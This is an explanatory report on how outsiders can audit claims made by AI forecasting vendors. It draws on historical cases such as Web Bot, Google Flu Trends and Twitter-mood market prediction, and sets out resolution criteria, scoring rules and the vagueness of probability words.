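# Auditing AI prediction systems whose claims cannot be checked

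## AI forecasting tools and what makes a claim uncheckable

An AI forecasting tool is software that estimates how likely a future event is, such as a war, a riot, an election result or a change in interest rates. Many recent ones use a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. The customers are insurers, investors, governments and companies with staff in unstable places. In late October 2026 the American intelligence firm Redpoint Advisors launched Rift, which, according to Intelligence Online's *IA prédictive* (2026), analyses a wide range of local data to rate a country's risk of conflict and protest. Malinga's *AI helps SASRIA forecast national risks* (2026) reports that South Africa's state-owned insurer, SASRIA, and the country's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research combine AI with social-science expertise to spot the conditions that come before unrest.

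A vendor is whoever makes or sells an AI prediction system and makes claims about it. An auditor is any outsider who evaluates those claims, such as a buyer, journalist, researcher or regulator, and normally has no privileged access. Sound and empty claims can look much the same in a brochure, but the auditor cannot start by assuming that the claims are hype, because some of these tools are good. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by a margin too small to distinguish from chance.

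### From question to probability

A language model alone knows little about events after its training data end, so developers surround it with a program, often called a scaffold, that leads it through a research process. Cassi AI has let others describe its scaffold in public. The company's system competes on ForecastBench, a contest in which AI systems answer questions about future events. It was the top AI entry when the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the contest, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026.

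Suppose the question is whether serious unrest will break out in a country next month. Cassi's system generates sub-questions, such as whether an election is due or the unions have called a strike, and turns them into search queries. It retrieves current material and filters out anything irrelevant or stale. Several language models each make a forecast from the remaining material, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability, say 12%.

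Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the price works as a probability. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, an earlier post by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reports that on these questions Cassi's system compares its forecast with the market price and, if the two differ a lot, gives a model the chance to revise. This step cut the system's error score by nearly 0.01, at a time when 0.017 separated the best AI systems from the best humans. This matters for an audit because a good part of the system's standing came from looking at what other people already thought.

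Other designs are simpler. xAI gave its Grok model the question and some search tools, ran it eight times and averaged the answers. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) adds a final statistical correction to counter the biases of language models.

AI forecasting tools give users answers quickly. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked a tool from the vendor FutureSearch how likely it was that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the tool had started three sub-agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes it answered 7%, cited 212 sources and charged $8. De Neufville (2026), who works with the vendor Preseen, sees speed and capacity as the great advantage of such systems over people in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. Preseen's agent has worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic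 and followed Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. But AI agents also fail to open some web pages that any person could read, so a system may have read less than it could have.

### Where the standards came from

People were scoring forecasters before AI forecasting tools existed. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about where the cold war was heading. According to *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026), he collected verifiable predictions from a widening range of experts and waited to see which came true. The specialists did barely better than random guessing, a result Tetlock published in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*.

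IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, then turned the method into a tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* dates the work to 2011–2015 and describes teams competing to get the best probabilities from a large, scattered crowd of volunteers. Tetlock co-led one team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of people. He called the best of them superforecasters, and the word now means people whose records in forecasting tournaments are among the best.

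IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* made several forecasting practices normal. IARPA promised to test accuracy "against real events", which requires each question to have a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer, and each forecast to be recorded before the answer is known. Forecasters gave numbers instead of words like "likely". The agency also set its target beforehand, which was to improve on state-of-the-art forecasts by more than 50 percent. IARPA (2017) later announced the release of millions of forecasts from the Good Judgment team, which anyone can now score again.

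Some vendors accept these norms. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* gives more weight to live public contests than to the company's own tests, because a vendor cannot grade its own work in a public contest. But no rule requires vendors to enter one, and many vendors support their claims in other ways.

### What vendors claim

The simplest claim is a single warning. The company EarlyWarn.ai shows a sample on its home page, *Intelligence Infrastructure for Systemic Risk*. In the sample, the risk state is "HIGH" and "Escalating", financial and infrastructure signals "are beginning to align", and the client is advised to review exposure and liquidity. The sample contains no event, date or threshold. By contrast, Fortune's *Wall Street is gaining access to new catastrophe models* (2026) reports a forecast from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, whose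 model in mid-May 2026 gave a 20% chance that Iran's regime would not survive into 2027. That forecast has a probability and a deadline, although people could still disagree about what counts as survival.

Some vendors also cite an accuracy percentage, a practice that predates language models. Heires (2019), in *In Geopolitical Risk Management, a Chance for AI*, quotes the chief executive of the risk-scoring firm GeoQuant on a prediction rate of 76%, "far greater than the existing industry rate". In the same interview, he grants that the firm's scores cannot predict the future. In Seerist's more recent *A Case Study in Forecasting Global Unrest and Instability*, an unnamed third party finds that the company's models gave "pre-indicators" of protests, coups and violence in remote parts of Africa with 70% accuracy. A buyer can learn little from a bare percentage, even a true one, because, as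 Alexander points out, a forecaster can be right every time if the questions are about whether the sun will rise.

Claims to equal or beat the best forecasters are usually more specific, since they have to name an opponent. *AIA Forecaster* reports that its system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but did worse than the market consensus on a harder set of questions, which shows how much the choice of opponent matters. The vendor Lightning Rod goes further, claiming that "nothing forecasts better" than its Foresight V4 model. It bases this claim on a test using Polymarket questions that had already resolved.

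The remaining kind of evidence is profit. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the betting exchange Kalshi in seven months. Luck can also produce such stories when losers don't report their results, even though profit looks like the strongest evidence.

### An invented vendor, and some terms

These claims are easier to compare using one example, a hypothetical vendor that sells unrest forecasts for 100 countries. Each month it tells subscribers whether serious unrest will occur in each country, making 1,200 yes-or-no predictions a year. It advertises "90% accuracy" on its website. Between the monthly forecasts, it sends alerts such as "elevated risk of serious unrest in Country A in the coming weeks". It publishes no list of past predictions and describes its method as a proprietary AI that monitors thousands of sources.

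The examples in the table use this vendor where they can.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution criteria | The written rule, fixed in advance, that says which outcome, source and date decide whether a prediction came true | "Yes" if a named news agency reports ten or more deaths in riots in Country A between 1 and 31 July |
| Track record | The complete list of a system's past predictions with their dates and outcomes, misses included | All 1,200 of last year's predictions, next to what happened |
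| Base rate | How often events of a given kind happen; the simplest forecast | Unrest in 10 of 100 countries in a typical month gives 10% |
| Hit rate | The share of yes-or-no predictions that came true | 90 correct out of 100 gives 90% |
| Calibration | Events given a probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities | Of 50 countries given 30%, about 15 have unrest |
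| Discrimination | The ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not | Countries that had unrest got 60% on average, the others 5% |
| Proper scoring rule | A scoring formula under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what they really believe | Someone who believes 70% cannot expect to gain by saying 95% |
| Brier score | The squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), averaged over questions; lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25 | 80% for an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
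| Skill | Improvement over a stated comparison forecast | A Brier score of 0.07 where the base rate alone scores 0.09 |
| Backtest | A test on events whose outcomes are already known | Running the system in 2026 on the unrest of 2024 |
| Leakage | Any route by which information from after the forecast date reaches a system during a backtest | A search limited to March returns a page that its editor updated in April |
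| Nowcasting | Estimating the present value of something before official figures appear | This week's flu cases, ahead of the health agency's count |
| Sealed prediction | A prediction that the forecaster fixes and timestamps before the outcome, so that nobody can change it or quietly drop it | The vendor lodges its July list with a third party on 30 June |

### What may be missing

The invented vendor's alert has no resolution criteria. "Serious" could mean a large march or a hundred deaths. "Elevated" implies a comparison with some normal level that the vendor never gives, and "the coming weeks" has no end date. The vendor can count rioting in the ninth week as a success, and if nothing happens, it can say that the risk was elevated but the country was fortunate. An auditor cannot mark even one prediction right or wrong, and so cannot carry out any later step of an audit.

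A percentage can conceal the same gap. Seerist's 70% might be the share of violent events that followed an indicator, or the share of indicators that preceded a violent event. A system that always raised the alarm everywhere would do perfectly on the first measure but badly on the second.

Even when the criteria for a correct prediction are clear, an auditor needs the full track record. Fortune reports that a model from the risk-analysis company Verisk, launched in October 2023, has correctly predicted six out of seven government collapses since then, including the fall of Bashar al-Assad in Syria. A collapse is a reasonably definite event, but this count covers only governments that fell. A model that flagged every country would have scored seven out of seven, so the auditor also needs to know how many of the governments flagged by Verisk's model are still standing.

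Success stories have the same weakness to a greater degree. Seerist describes two, from Senegal in 2024 and Sudan in 2021, in which its stability scores fell beforehand. In Senegal, the sharp drop came on 9 February, the day nationwide protests erupted, so some of the apparent foresight may be fast reporting. The coup attempt in Sudan happened in September 2021, but Seerist dates the launch of its early warning system to 2022 (an earlier product may explain the difference). Even if both warnings were real and timely, a buyer cannot work out from two cases the vendor picked afterwards how often the scores fell and nothing followed.

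When a forecast's inputs are undisclosed, an auditor cannot tell where its accuracy comes from. It may come from market prices, from human analysts or, in a backtest, from leakage. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 forecasters on ForecastBench had scored worse on market questions than the price they were given, so a program that copied the price would have beaten them all. Political scientists reviewed GeoQuant's scores before release, and the company's chief executive called the human element critical to their quality. A buyer would want to know the source of the accuracy, because market prices are often free to read and analysts may leave.

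Secrecy about inputs is nonetheless the least harmful of these gaps. In July 2026, three entries from the company Torchcast topped ForecastBench's preliminary ranking, though Torchcast describes its method only as a proprietary system of several agents. The scores are still informative because ForecastBench supplied the questions and kept the record. Outsiders can measure how well a closed system forecasts this way, but they can't learn why it forecasts well or whether it will continue to.

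### Uncheckable and merely unchecked

A claim is uncheckable in principle if no outcome could count against it. The Country A alert is an example, and access to the vendor's servers would help only if someone there had written down a definition before sending it. A claim is merely unchecked if evidence could settle it but no outsider has yet examined that evidence. The claim of "90% accuracy" probably belongs here. The vendor ought to have a list of its monthly predictions, and an auditor with that list and the vendor's definition of unrest could recalculate the figure in an afternoon. If the vendor kept no list, or decided what counted as unrest after each month was over, the figure for past years can never be checked, although an auditor could still test next year's predictions.

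A single probability forecast is nearly impossible to refute, however clearly the vendor words it, because a forecast of 7% is compatible with the event happening and with it not happening. A few hundred such forecasts can be tested together, and they fail badly if events given a 7% chance happen a third of the time.

Alexander's question about respiratory infections falls between the two categories. It has a date, 2040, and a threshold, a fall by half. Preseen's system put the chance at 8.8%, FutureSearch put it at 7%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%, depending on how one read an ambiguity in the wording. The forecasts are consistent, but their agreement doesn't show that they are accurate, because all three forecasters could share a mistake. FutureSearch also warned that the United States does not routinely count colds across the population, so in 2040 there may be no figure to settle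 the question.

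## Earlier systems that predicted from web searches and online mood

People were trying to predict events from what others typed online years before language models could forecast. Four attempts became widely known: a secret program called Web Bot, Google's flu tracker, a study of Twitter mood and the stock market, and election forecasts that counted tweets. Their makers had very different standards. Web Bot's operators sold prophecies, while Google tested its system on data it had held back and published new estimates every week.

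### Web Bot

Clif High created Web Bot in 1997, at first to predict share prices. The program collected text from news sites, blogs and forums and searched it for words in a lexicon, which had about 300,000 entries by 2008. Each entry had numerical values for emotional qualities such as intensity, immediacy and duration, and these values went into a computer model. High and his associate George Ure interpreted the results and sold them to subscribers as "ALTA reports", short for "asymmetric language trend analysis". They kept the software largely secret.

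After the events, High and Ure said that their reports had foretold the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States, the Indian Ocean earthquake of 2004 and Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Vague reports are easy to match to events afterwards. A passage about rising tension and a disaster linked to water would seem striking to subscribers who reread it after a hurricane, a tsunami or a dam failure, while nobody goes back to the passages that match nothing. The earthquake claim also lacks any plausible mechanism. Online talk might reveal what people collectively know or feel about share prices, but nobody posting in 2004 knew that an earthquake was coming.

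Web Bot's best-known prediction was that a cataclysm would occur on 21 December 2012. The date was specific, but the event might be a reversal of the Earth's magnetic poles or a series of small nuclear attacks leading up to a large one, so supporters could have counted almost any catastrophe as a success.

Other predictions were specific enough to be proved wrong. High and Ure predicted a massive earthquake in Vancouver and the Pacific Northwest in December 2008 and a collapse of the dollar in 2011, and neither happened. They also predicted that Israel would bomb Iran and that the Obama administration would fall into chaos. Israel did bomb Iran in 2024 and 2025, long after Obama had left office, so whether that prediction counts as a success depends on its deadline.

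A few remembered hits and misses are not a reliable sample, so they cannot establish Web Bot's success rate. To calculate one, an auditor would need the full track record and the criteria for deciding whether each prediction came true, but not the secret software. The result would still measure High and Ure's interpretations as much as the program.

### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 as a nowcasting system. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publish the percentage of doctor visits that involve flu-like illness, but with a delay of one to two weeks. People who feel ill often search for their symptoms straight away, so Google hoped to use searches to estimate the same percentage within about a day.

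Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, describe how Google chose its data. The engineers took the 50 million most common search queries in the United States and tested each one separately against the CDC's figures. They ranked the queries by how well they fitted and kept the best 45. The final model was a straight line:

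logit(I) = α × logit(Q) + error

Here I is the share of doctor visits that involve flu-like illness, and Q is the share of Google searches that use one of the 45 queries. The logit of a share p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the range between 0 and 1 over the whole number line so that a straight line can fit the data. The engineers estimated the slope, α, from past data.

They then tested the model on 42 weeks of data that they had not used to fit it. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures, where 1 means that two series rise and fall in exact proportion. Many vendors today offer no test this good. But the test weeks, like the earlier ones, contained only ordinary seasonal flu. With 50 million candidate queries and only 128 weeks of data per region, some queries were bound to fit for reasons unrelated to flu. "High school basketball" ranked in the top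 100 because basketball and flu share a season. The final model left it out, but other queries could have tracked winter instead of flu and been harder to notice.

Flu Trends barely detected the new strain of H1N1 flu that reached the United States in spring 2009. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a paper by Google and CDC staff, put the correlation at 0.29 for the pandemic's first wave, compared with 0.91 before the pandemic. Queries about complications, such as bronchitis and "pnumonia" (a common misspelling), supplied 48% of the model's search volume, while queries about flu symptoms supplied only 8%. Relative to the number of doctor visits, people searched for complications less in 2009 than they had before.

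Cook and colleagues nonetheless concluded that the model had performed well during the pandemic. Its correlation over the whole period was 0.91, because the much larger autumn wave dominated the calculation. Olson and colleagues instead measured the size of the spring wave and found that Flu Trends had detected only 3% of the excess illness in the official data. The 3% figure is more relevant because the main purpose of such a system is early detection.

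Google rebuilt the model in September 2009 with about 160 queries. The new version had a correlation of 0.95 for the first wave, but the engineers had used data from that wave to build it. Olson and colleagues measured performance separately for the fitting period and for live use. Nationally, the original model explained 91% of the weekly variation in flu during fitting and 64% in live use. In New York, its figure fell from 89% to 3%. The rebuilt model's national figure fell from 94% to 73%.

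Flu Trends also began to err in the other direction, overestimating flu in 100 of 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. At the peak of the 2012–13 season, it put flu-like illness at 10.6% of doctor visits, when the official figure was 6.1%. Yet its estimates for that season explained 90% of the variation in the official series, because two series can be highly correlated even when one is far too high. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of predicting 2, 3, 4 and 5 when the true values are 12, 13, 14 and 15, where the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is wrong by ten.

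Outsiders struggled to find the cause because Google did not disclose the queries. News coverage may have led healthy people to search for flu. Google had also changed its search engine in 2011 and 2012, when it began suggesting further search terms and offering possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. These changes could increase flu searches without any increase in flu. The company revised the model again in 2013 and 2014, then closed the service in 2015.

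Outsiders could still measure the errors, since Google had published its estimates. Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared all of them, from 2007 to 2015, with the simple rule that this week's figure will equal the CDC's latest one. The official figure averaged roughly 2% of doctor visits. The rule was wrong by 0.20 percentage points on average, and Flu Trends by 0.38. This comparison slightly favored the rule, because the researchers used the CDC's final revised figures, which nobody had at the time. With first-release figures, the errors were 0.27 for the rule and 0.42 for Flu Trends.

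Katsikopoulos and colleagues attribute the rule's success to its simplicity. In *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, the economist Jennifer Castle accepts that complex models should be tested against simple rules, but suggests that this rule may have done better because it adapts, not because it is simple. It starts again from the newest figure every week, so it cannot stay wrong for two years, and a complex model could be built to do the same.

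Later work supports Castle's view and also shows that the search data were useful. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, corrected the system's estimates using its earlier estimates and the official figures from the previous three weeks. This cut the error by 44% over five seasons, and by 80% in 2012–13. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* reports that adding Flu Trends to estimates based on past official figures cut their error by 16% to 53%, depending on how much past data was used for fitting.

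Some researchers built replacements. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (2015) presents a model that allows for changes in how people search and outperformed Flu Trends using only public search data. A related model for individual states, presented in *Use Internet Search Data to Accurately Track State-Level Influenza Epidemics* (2020), beat the "same as last week" rule in every flu season from late 2014 to March 2020. The gains are smaller for forecasters who already have a good flu model, according to *Even a good influenza forecasting model can benefit from internet-based nowcasts*. Even Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, the critics who had drawn most attention to the overestimates, wrote in *Twitter* (2014) that such problems were not inherent to the field.

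Google did not routinely compare its estimates with the latest official figure. If it had, its engineers would have seen within a few months of August 2011 that the estimates were running high, and could have corrected them.

### Twitter mood and the stock market

Flu Trends estimated current flu activity, but Bollen, Mao and Zeng (2010), in *Twitter mood predicts the stock market*, tried to predict the daily movements of the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies. They collected 9.9 million tweets from 2008 and kept those in which people described their own state with phrases such as "I feel" or "makes me". A program called OpinionFinder scored the tweets as positive or negative. The researchers also built their own program to score six moods: calm, alert, sure, vital, kind and happy.

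The researchers first looked for moods that changed before the market did. For each of the seven mood series, they tested whether adding the mood of previous days improved a prediction based on past price changes alone. They ran each test with one to seven days of history, for a total of 49 tests. Seven gave a p-value below 0.1, meaning a result at least that strong would occur less than 10% of the time if mood had no predictive value. Chance alone would produce about five. Five of the seven were for calm, with histories of two to six days. These five tests share most of their data and so tend to succeed or fail together, which makes them weaker evidence of a pattern than five independent results would be.

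Next, the researchers trained a neural network on eight sets of inputs and tested it on the 15 trading days from 1 to 19 December 2008. Using past prices and calm, the network got the direction right on 13 days, or 86.7%. (The abstract gives 87.6%, which is not a possible score on 15 days.) Using past prices alone, it was right on 11 days, so the headline result depends on a difference of two days. With the other six sets of inputs, it was right on 7 to 12 days.

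If each day is a coin toss, the chance of guessing at least 13 of 15 days correctly is 0.37%. There are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 equally likely sequences of right and wrong guesses. Of these, 105 have exactly 13 right, 15 have 14 right and one has all 15 right, which makes 121 in total. Bollen and colleagues give 0.32%, the chance of exactly 13. For a single test chosen in advance, this would be strong evidence.

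But the researchers tried more than one combination. If each try has a 0.37% chance of reaching 13, the chance that at least one of k independent tries does is 1 − (1 − 0.0037)ᵏ.

| What the calculation allows for | Tries | Chance of at least one score of 13 or more |
|---|---|---|
| A single test, chosen in advance | 1 | 0.37% |
| The eight sets of inputs | 8 | 2.9% |
| All 49 combinations of mood and history | 49 | 17% |
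| Eight sets of inputs and about 11 possible test periods | 87 | 28% |

Bollen and colleagues allowed for the choice of test period, which gave them 3.4%, but not for the choice of inputs. The table is only a rough guide. They used the 49 earlier tests to decide how many days of history to give the network, and did not run the 15-day test on all 49 combinations. The tries also overlapped, which lowers the true chance, and any unreported tries would raise it.

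A coin flip is also too low a baseline, since the network already got 11 days right from prices alone. A method whose true accuracy is 11 in 15 will get 13 or more days right about 19% of the time. On this comparison, the improvement from adding calm could easily be luck.

In *Shy of the Character Limit*, Lachanski and Pav (2017) also found a possible leak. To put the moods on a common scale, Bollen and colleagues compared each day's mood with the average for a window of days before and after it. Suppose the market falls on Thursday and people become less calm. That lowers the window's average calm, so Monday looks calmer, and Monday's score contains information about Thursday's fall. In simulations, Lachanski and Pav showed that this can make mood appear to predict the market even if it only reacts to the market. Bollen and colleagues used unadjusted scores for the 15-day test, but did not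 say which scores they used for the 49 earlier tests.

Lachanski and Pav then tried to reproduce the effect. They bought tweets from Twitter that covered about 90% of the original data. The original software was proprietary, so they made their own calm scores. One of their measures showed some relationship with the market within the original dates, but the relationship disappeared when they added seven months of earlier tweets, which Bollen and colleagues had left out without explanation. On 40 trading days at the end of 2008, adding mood raised the number of days a simple model predicted correctly from 24 to 25 and lowered the number for a more flexible model from 27 to 23.

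This is good evidence against the claim but does not refute it. Defenders can still say that the original software measured calm better than the substitute did, and outsiders cannot check this.

A hedge fund, Derwent Capital Markets, also tried the idea commercially. It hired Bollen and Mao as consultants and raised tens of millions of dollars, but the fund closed in less than a year. Derwent tried to continue by selling its mood data to traders, but its assets fetched only about £120,000 at auction, against a guide price of £5 million. Funds close for many reasons, but one with a signal that was 86.7% accurate would have had little reason to stop using it. Pav had calculated that a strategy with that accuracy would have a Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, of more than eight, far higher than that of any published strategy for timing the market.

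The researchers could easily have settled the matter with a second test in which they fixed the mood, the number of days and the software, then sealed a prediction every morning for a few months.

### Election forecasts from Twitter

Researchers who count tweets about political parties have to decide which parties to include, though they don't need a theory of mood. In 2010 Andranik Tumasjan and three colleagues published a study of about 100,000 tweets from the weeks before Germany's federal election of September 2009. The tweets mentioned the six parties in parliament or their leading politicians. Each party's share of these mentions differed from its share of the vote by an average of 1.65 percentage points, which was close to the accuracy of the polls.

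Andreas Jungherr, Pascal Jürgens and Harald Schoen replied in 2012 that the result depended on choices the study had not justified. The Pirate Party, which campaigned on internet freedom, was not among the six parties counted. When Jungherr and his colleagues included it, it had more mentions than any other party, but it won 2% of the vote. They also found that changing the dates of the count changed the size of the error.

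Polls at the time usually grouped small parties under "other", so a forecaster working before the election could reasonably have left out the Pirates. But Tumasjan and his colleagues published after the election, so a reader cannot tell whether they would have chosen the same parties and dates without knowing the result.

The computer scientist Daniel Gayo-Avello reviewed this literature in 2012 and 2013 and found that the problem was widespread. Almost all the papers "predicted" elections that were already over. He also objected that Twitter users were not typical voters, that the tools for measuring sentiment were crude, and that researchers seldom compared their results with a simple rule such as "the incumbent wins". Publishing a counting rule before the vote would have answered the first objection, and forecasting a few elections this way would have shown how much the others mattered.

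### Which faults carry over to language models

Language models have largely fixed the crude reading of text. Lachanski and Pav quote a tweet whose author wants to see another man's therapist because he is "more composed than I am". A program that counts words will score this as calm, but a current language model can recognise the anxiety. *The New Quant* (Fu, 2025), a survey of more than fifty studies of language models in finance, notes that the models sometimes outperform word lists on complex material.

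The evidence that online sentiment can help predict markets has also improved. Adams, Ajello and colleagues at the US Federal Reserve built an index of financial sentiment from Twitter and found that its overnight level helped predict the next day's stock returns (*More than Words*, 2023). Sentiment about finance has a more obvious connection to share prices than how calm the general public feels. According to Fu, signals from language models can predict returns in some settings, often around identifiable events such as earnings announcements. But Fu also finds that studies are inconsistent in reporting trading costs and controlling leakage. A survey of the literature will also tend to miss failures that nobody published. A vendor's claim that its sentiment signal has some predictive value is therefore plausible, but a claim that clients will profit from it needs much stronger evidence.

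Trying many combinations is a bigger danger now than it was for Bollen and colleagues, who had seven mood series and seven lengths of history. A developer can also vary the language model, the instructions, the news sources and the number of runs, and can test thousands of versions on the same past data.

A language model with web access is less likely to repeat Flu Trends' 2009 failure in the same form, because it can read news reports about a new virus. Flu Trends used a fixed list of queries and a fixed slope, so such reports could affect its estimates only through people's searches. A language model's inputs can still change without warning when a search engine alters its rankings or a news site blocks automated readers, and the vendor may replace the underlying model. Scores from before such a change may not apply to the current system.

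Vague wording comes from the vendor more than from the technology. The EarlyWarn.ai sample names no event or date, the same defect as in Web Bot's reports, but a language model can just as easily give the probability that an event will happen by a set date. Vendors also have less excuse for tiny samples. Bollen and colleagues tested predictions of one index over 15 days, while a general forecasting system can answer hundreds of questions on unrelated subjects within a few months.

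Tests on past events, however, have become harder to trust. Google could hold back 42 weeks of flu data and be sure that its model, which consisted of 45 search queries and a slope, contained no information about those weeks. A language model's training data may include reports of the outcome, so keeping the test data out of the fitting is no longer enough.

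## Turning a vague prediction into one that can be scored

An auditor cannot score the invented vendor's alert, "elevated risk of serious unrest in Country A in the coming weeks", until somebody settles what it means. The auditor and the vendor can agree in advance on what future alerts will mean. For alerts already issued, the auditor has to rely on independent judges, which gives rougher results.

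### Why vague predictions seem to succeed

Suppose every country has a 10% chance of serious unrest in any month, whatever happened the month before. A vendor who picks a country at random and predicts unrest there within a month will be right 10% of the time. If the vendor allows three months, the chance rises to 27% (1 − 0.9³), and over a year it rises to 72%. Now suppose a riot, a general strike or a coup attempt would each count, and each has an independent 10% chance every month. The random prediction then comes true within three months 61% of the time (1 − 0.9⁹). Real unrest is concentrated in certain countries and periods, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how much a vendor can gain by leaving out the date and the threshold.

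Matching old alerts to events afterwards, as Web Bot's subscribers did, improves the odds further. If nothing happens, the vendor still has two defences, which Tetlock and Mellers describe in *Judging political judgment* (2014): "it almost happened" and "wait a bit longer". Either can be true. For example, Chinese and Japanese forces could come within moments of a fatal clash in the East China Sea and then pull back, and a forecaster who had given a clash a high probability might have judged the danger well. A threshold and a deadline stop a vendor from using either defence to change the score, though they don't prove the defence wrong.

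The paper *Probabilities Associated with Precise and Vague Forecasts* reports that people often trust a narrow forecast more than a wide one, even though the wide one is more likely to contain the true outcome. A vendor therefore has a reason to sound precise while committing to little. For example, a risk score of 7.3 out of 10 looks exact, but no event could contradict it.

### What readers hear in "likely"

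In March 1951 the American intelligence agencies wrote in a joint estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the wording, told a reader at the State Department that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The reader, who had assumed much lower odds, was startled. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence with him what odds they had meant. He recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

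Kent proposed fixing the meaning of "almost certain" at about 93%, "probable" at about 75%, and "probably not" at about 30%. Some colleagues, whom he called the poets, thought this gave language a false precision, and he never got an agreed vocabulary. A survey by his contemporary David Wark, reported in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement about "probable" and its equivalents but much disagreement about other phrases.

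Such misunderstandings can have serious consequences. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the Bay of Pigs invasion's chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing only that it had "a fair chance". According to *Value of Precision* (2017), Kennedy took this to mean that the odds were favourable.

Later surveys of the public found much the same spread as Kent had. The Youth Times' *If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It Is?* (2018) reports that when 1,700 people put numbers on 23 common expressions, most placed a "real possibility" between 20% and 80%. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* describes a quiz with more than 5,000 participants, in which answers varied most for "realistic possibility". British officials define that phrase as a 40–50% chance, so an official definition evidently does little to help readers who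 have never seen it.

Numbers also preserve information that words lose. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded the probabilities in 888,328 geopolitical forecasts into categories that match common verbal expressions. This consistently made the forecasts less accurate.

"Elevated risk" is even vaguer than "likely", since it could describe a rise from 1% to 2% or from 10% to 60%. A company might ignore the first and evacuate its staff over the second.

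### Writing the resolution criteria

To make the alert testable, an auditor has to supply six things. The table shows one way of doing so.

| Part | In the alert | In the rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Event | "Serious unrest" | Deaths in riots, or in clashes between protesters and security forces, in Country A |
| Threshold | None | Ten or more deaths in total |
| Source | None | Reports from one named international news agency |
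| Deadline | "The coming weeks" | Deaths between 1 and 31 July, local time, that the agency reports by 14 August |
| Probability | "Elevated" | 25%, against 10% in a typical month |
| Edge cases | None | Bombings do not count; if the agency gives a range of deaths, the lower figure applies; if it has reported nothing by 14 August, the answer is no |

The threshold should reflect what the customer cares about. Ten deaths may suit a company with staff in the country, while an insurer might prefer a sum for damaged property. The source must still exist when the prediction is scored and must cover the event, and the auditor should check that it has reported similar events before. The last date for reports should fall after the end of the forecast period, because death tolls often change for days after an event.

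Names can be ambiguous too. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave language models the question "Will MATS applications open in March?", which was about an academic programme that takes applications each year. One model interpreted the name correctly at first, but after it was given news snippets, it took MATS to mean the Mid-America Trucking Show and changed its answer from yes to no. Spelling out the name in the question could have prevented the mistake.

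In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) turned passages from 41 US intelligence reports into questions for an internal prediction market. The real passages are secret, so they published an invented one in the same style. In it, analysts assess "with moderate confidence" that Country X will be "more at risk of widespread internal violence" in the next year, and add that one group might confront another group's militia. Stastny and Lehner rewrote this as a question about whether the two groups would have a lethal confrontation before 1 January 2014. The confrontation had to kill at least 100 of the groups' members within a week, and a major news source had to confirm it.

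Even this careful wording is inconsistent about one date. The question covers events before 1 January, and a note defines "before" as up to the last second of the previous day. But under the resolution criteria, a confrontation "on or before" 1 January also counts. If the battle took place on New Year's Day, the answer would be yes under the criteria and no under the note. A second person who read the draft only to find a case that breaks it would have a good chance of catching this.

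### The clairvoyant test

Forecasters check a question's wording by imagining a clairvoyant who knows everything that will happen. The wording passes if the clairvoyant could answer without asking what the writer meant. "Will Country A have serious unrest in the coming weeks?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as serious and how many weeks the question covers.

Suppose the vendor sent its alert on 30 June. In mid-July, 50,000 people march through Country A's capital and a strike closes the port for three days, but nobody dies. On 20 August, riots over fuel prices kill 14 people. One auditor reads "serious unrest" as ten or more deaths in riots and "the coming weeks" as July, and marks the alert wrong. Another reads "serious unrest" as a protest of at least 10,000 people, also in July, and marks it right. Both readings are defensible, though a shipping company with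 cargo stuck in the port would probably side with the second auditor. An auditor who counted deaths but allowed eight weeks would also mark the alert right, but because of the August riots rather than the July protest.

A question that fails the test can sometimes still be answered. Stastny and Lehner deliberately left 28 of their 99 questions fuzzy, such as whether "elements of" a group would "seek to confront" a militia, and the market's administrators resolved all 28 at their own discretion. With a vendor's alerts, the vendor usually exercises that discretion.

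The test covers only the event. A question can pass it even if the forecast is only the word "elevated", so the auditor also has to get a number from the vendor. If the vendor will not give one, the auditor can treat each alert as a plain alarm and count how often unrest follows.

### Whose prediction is it?

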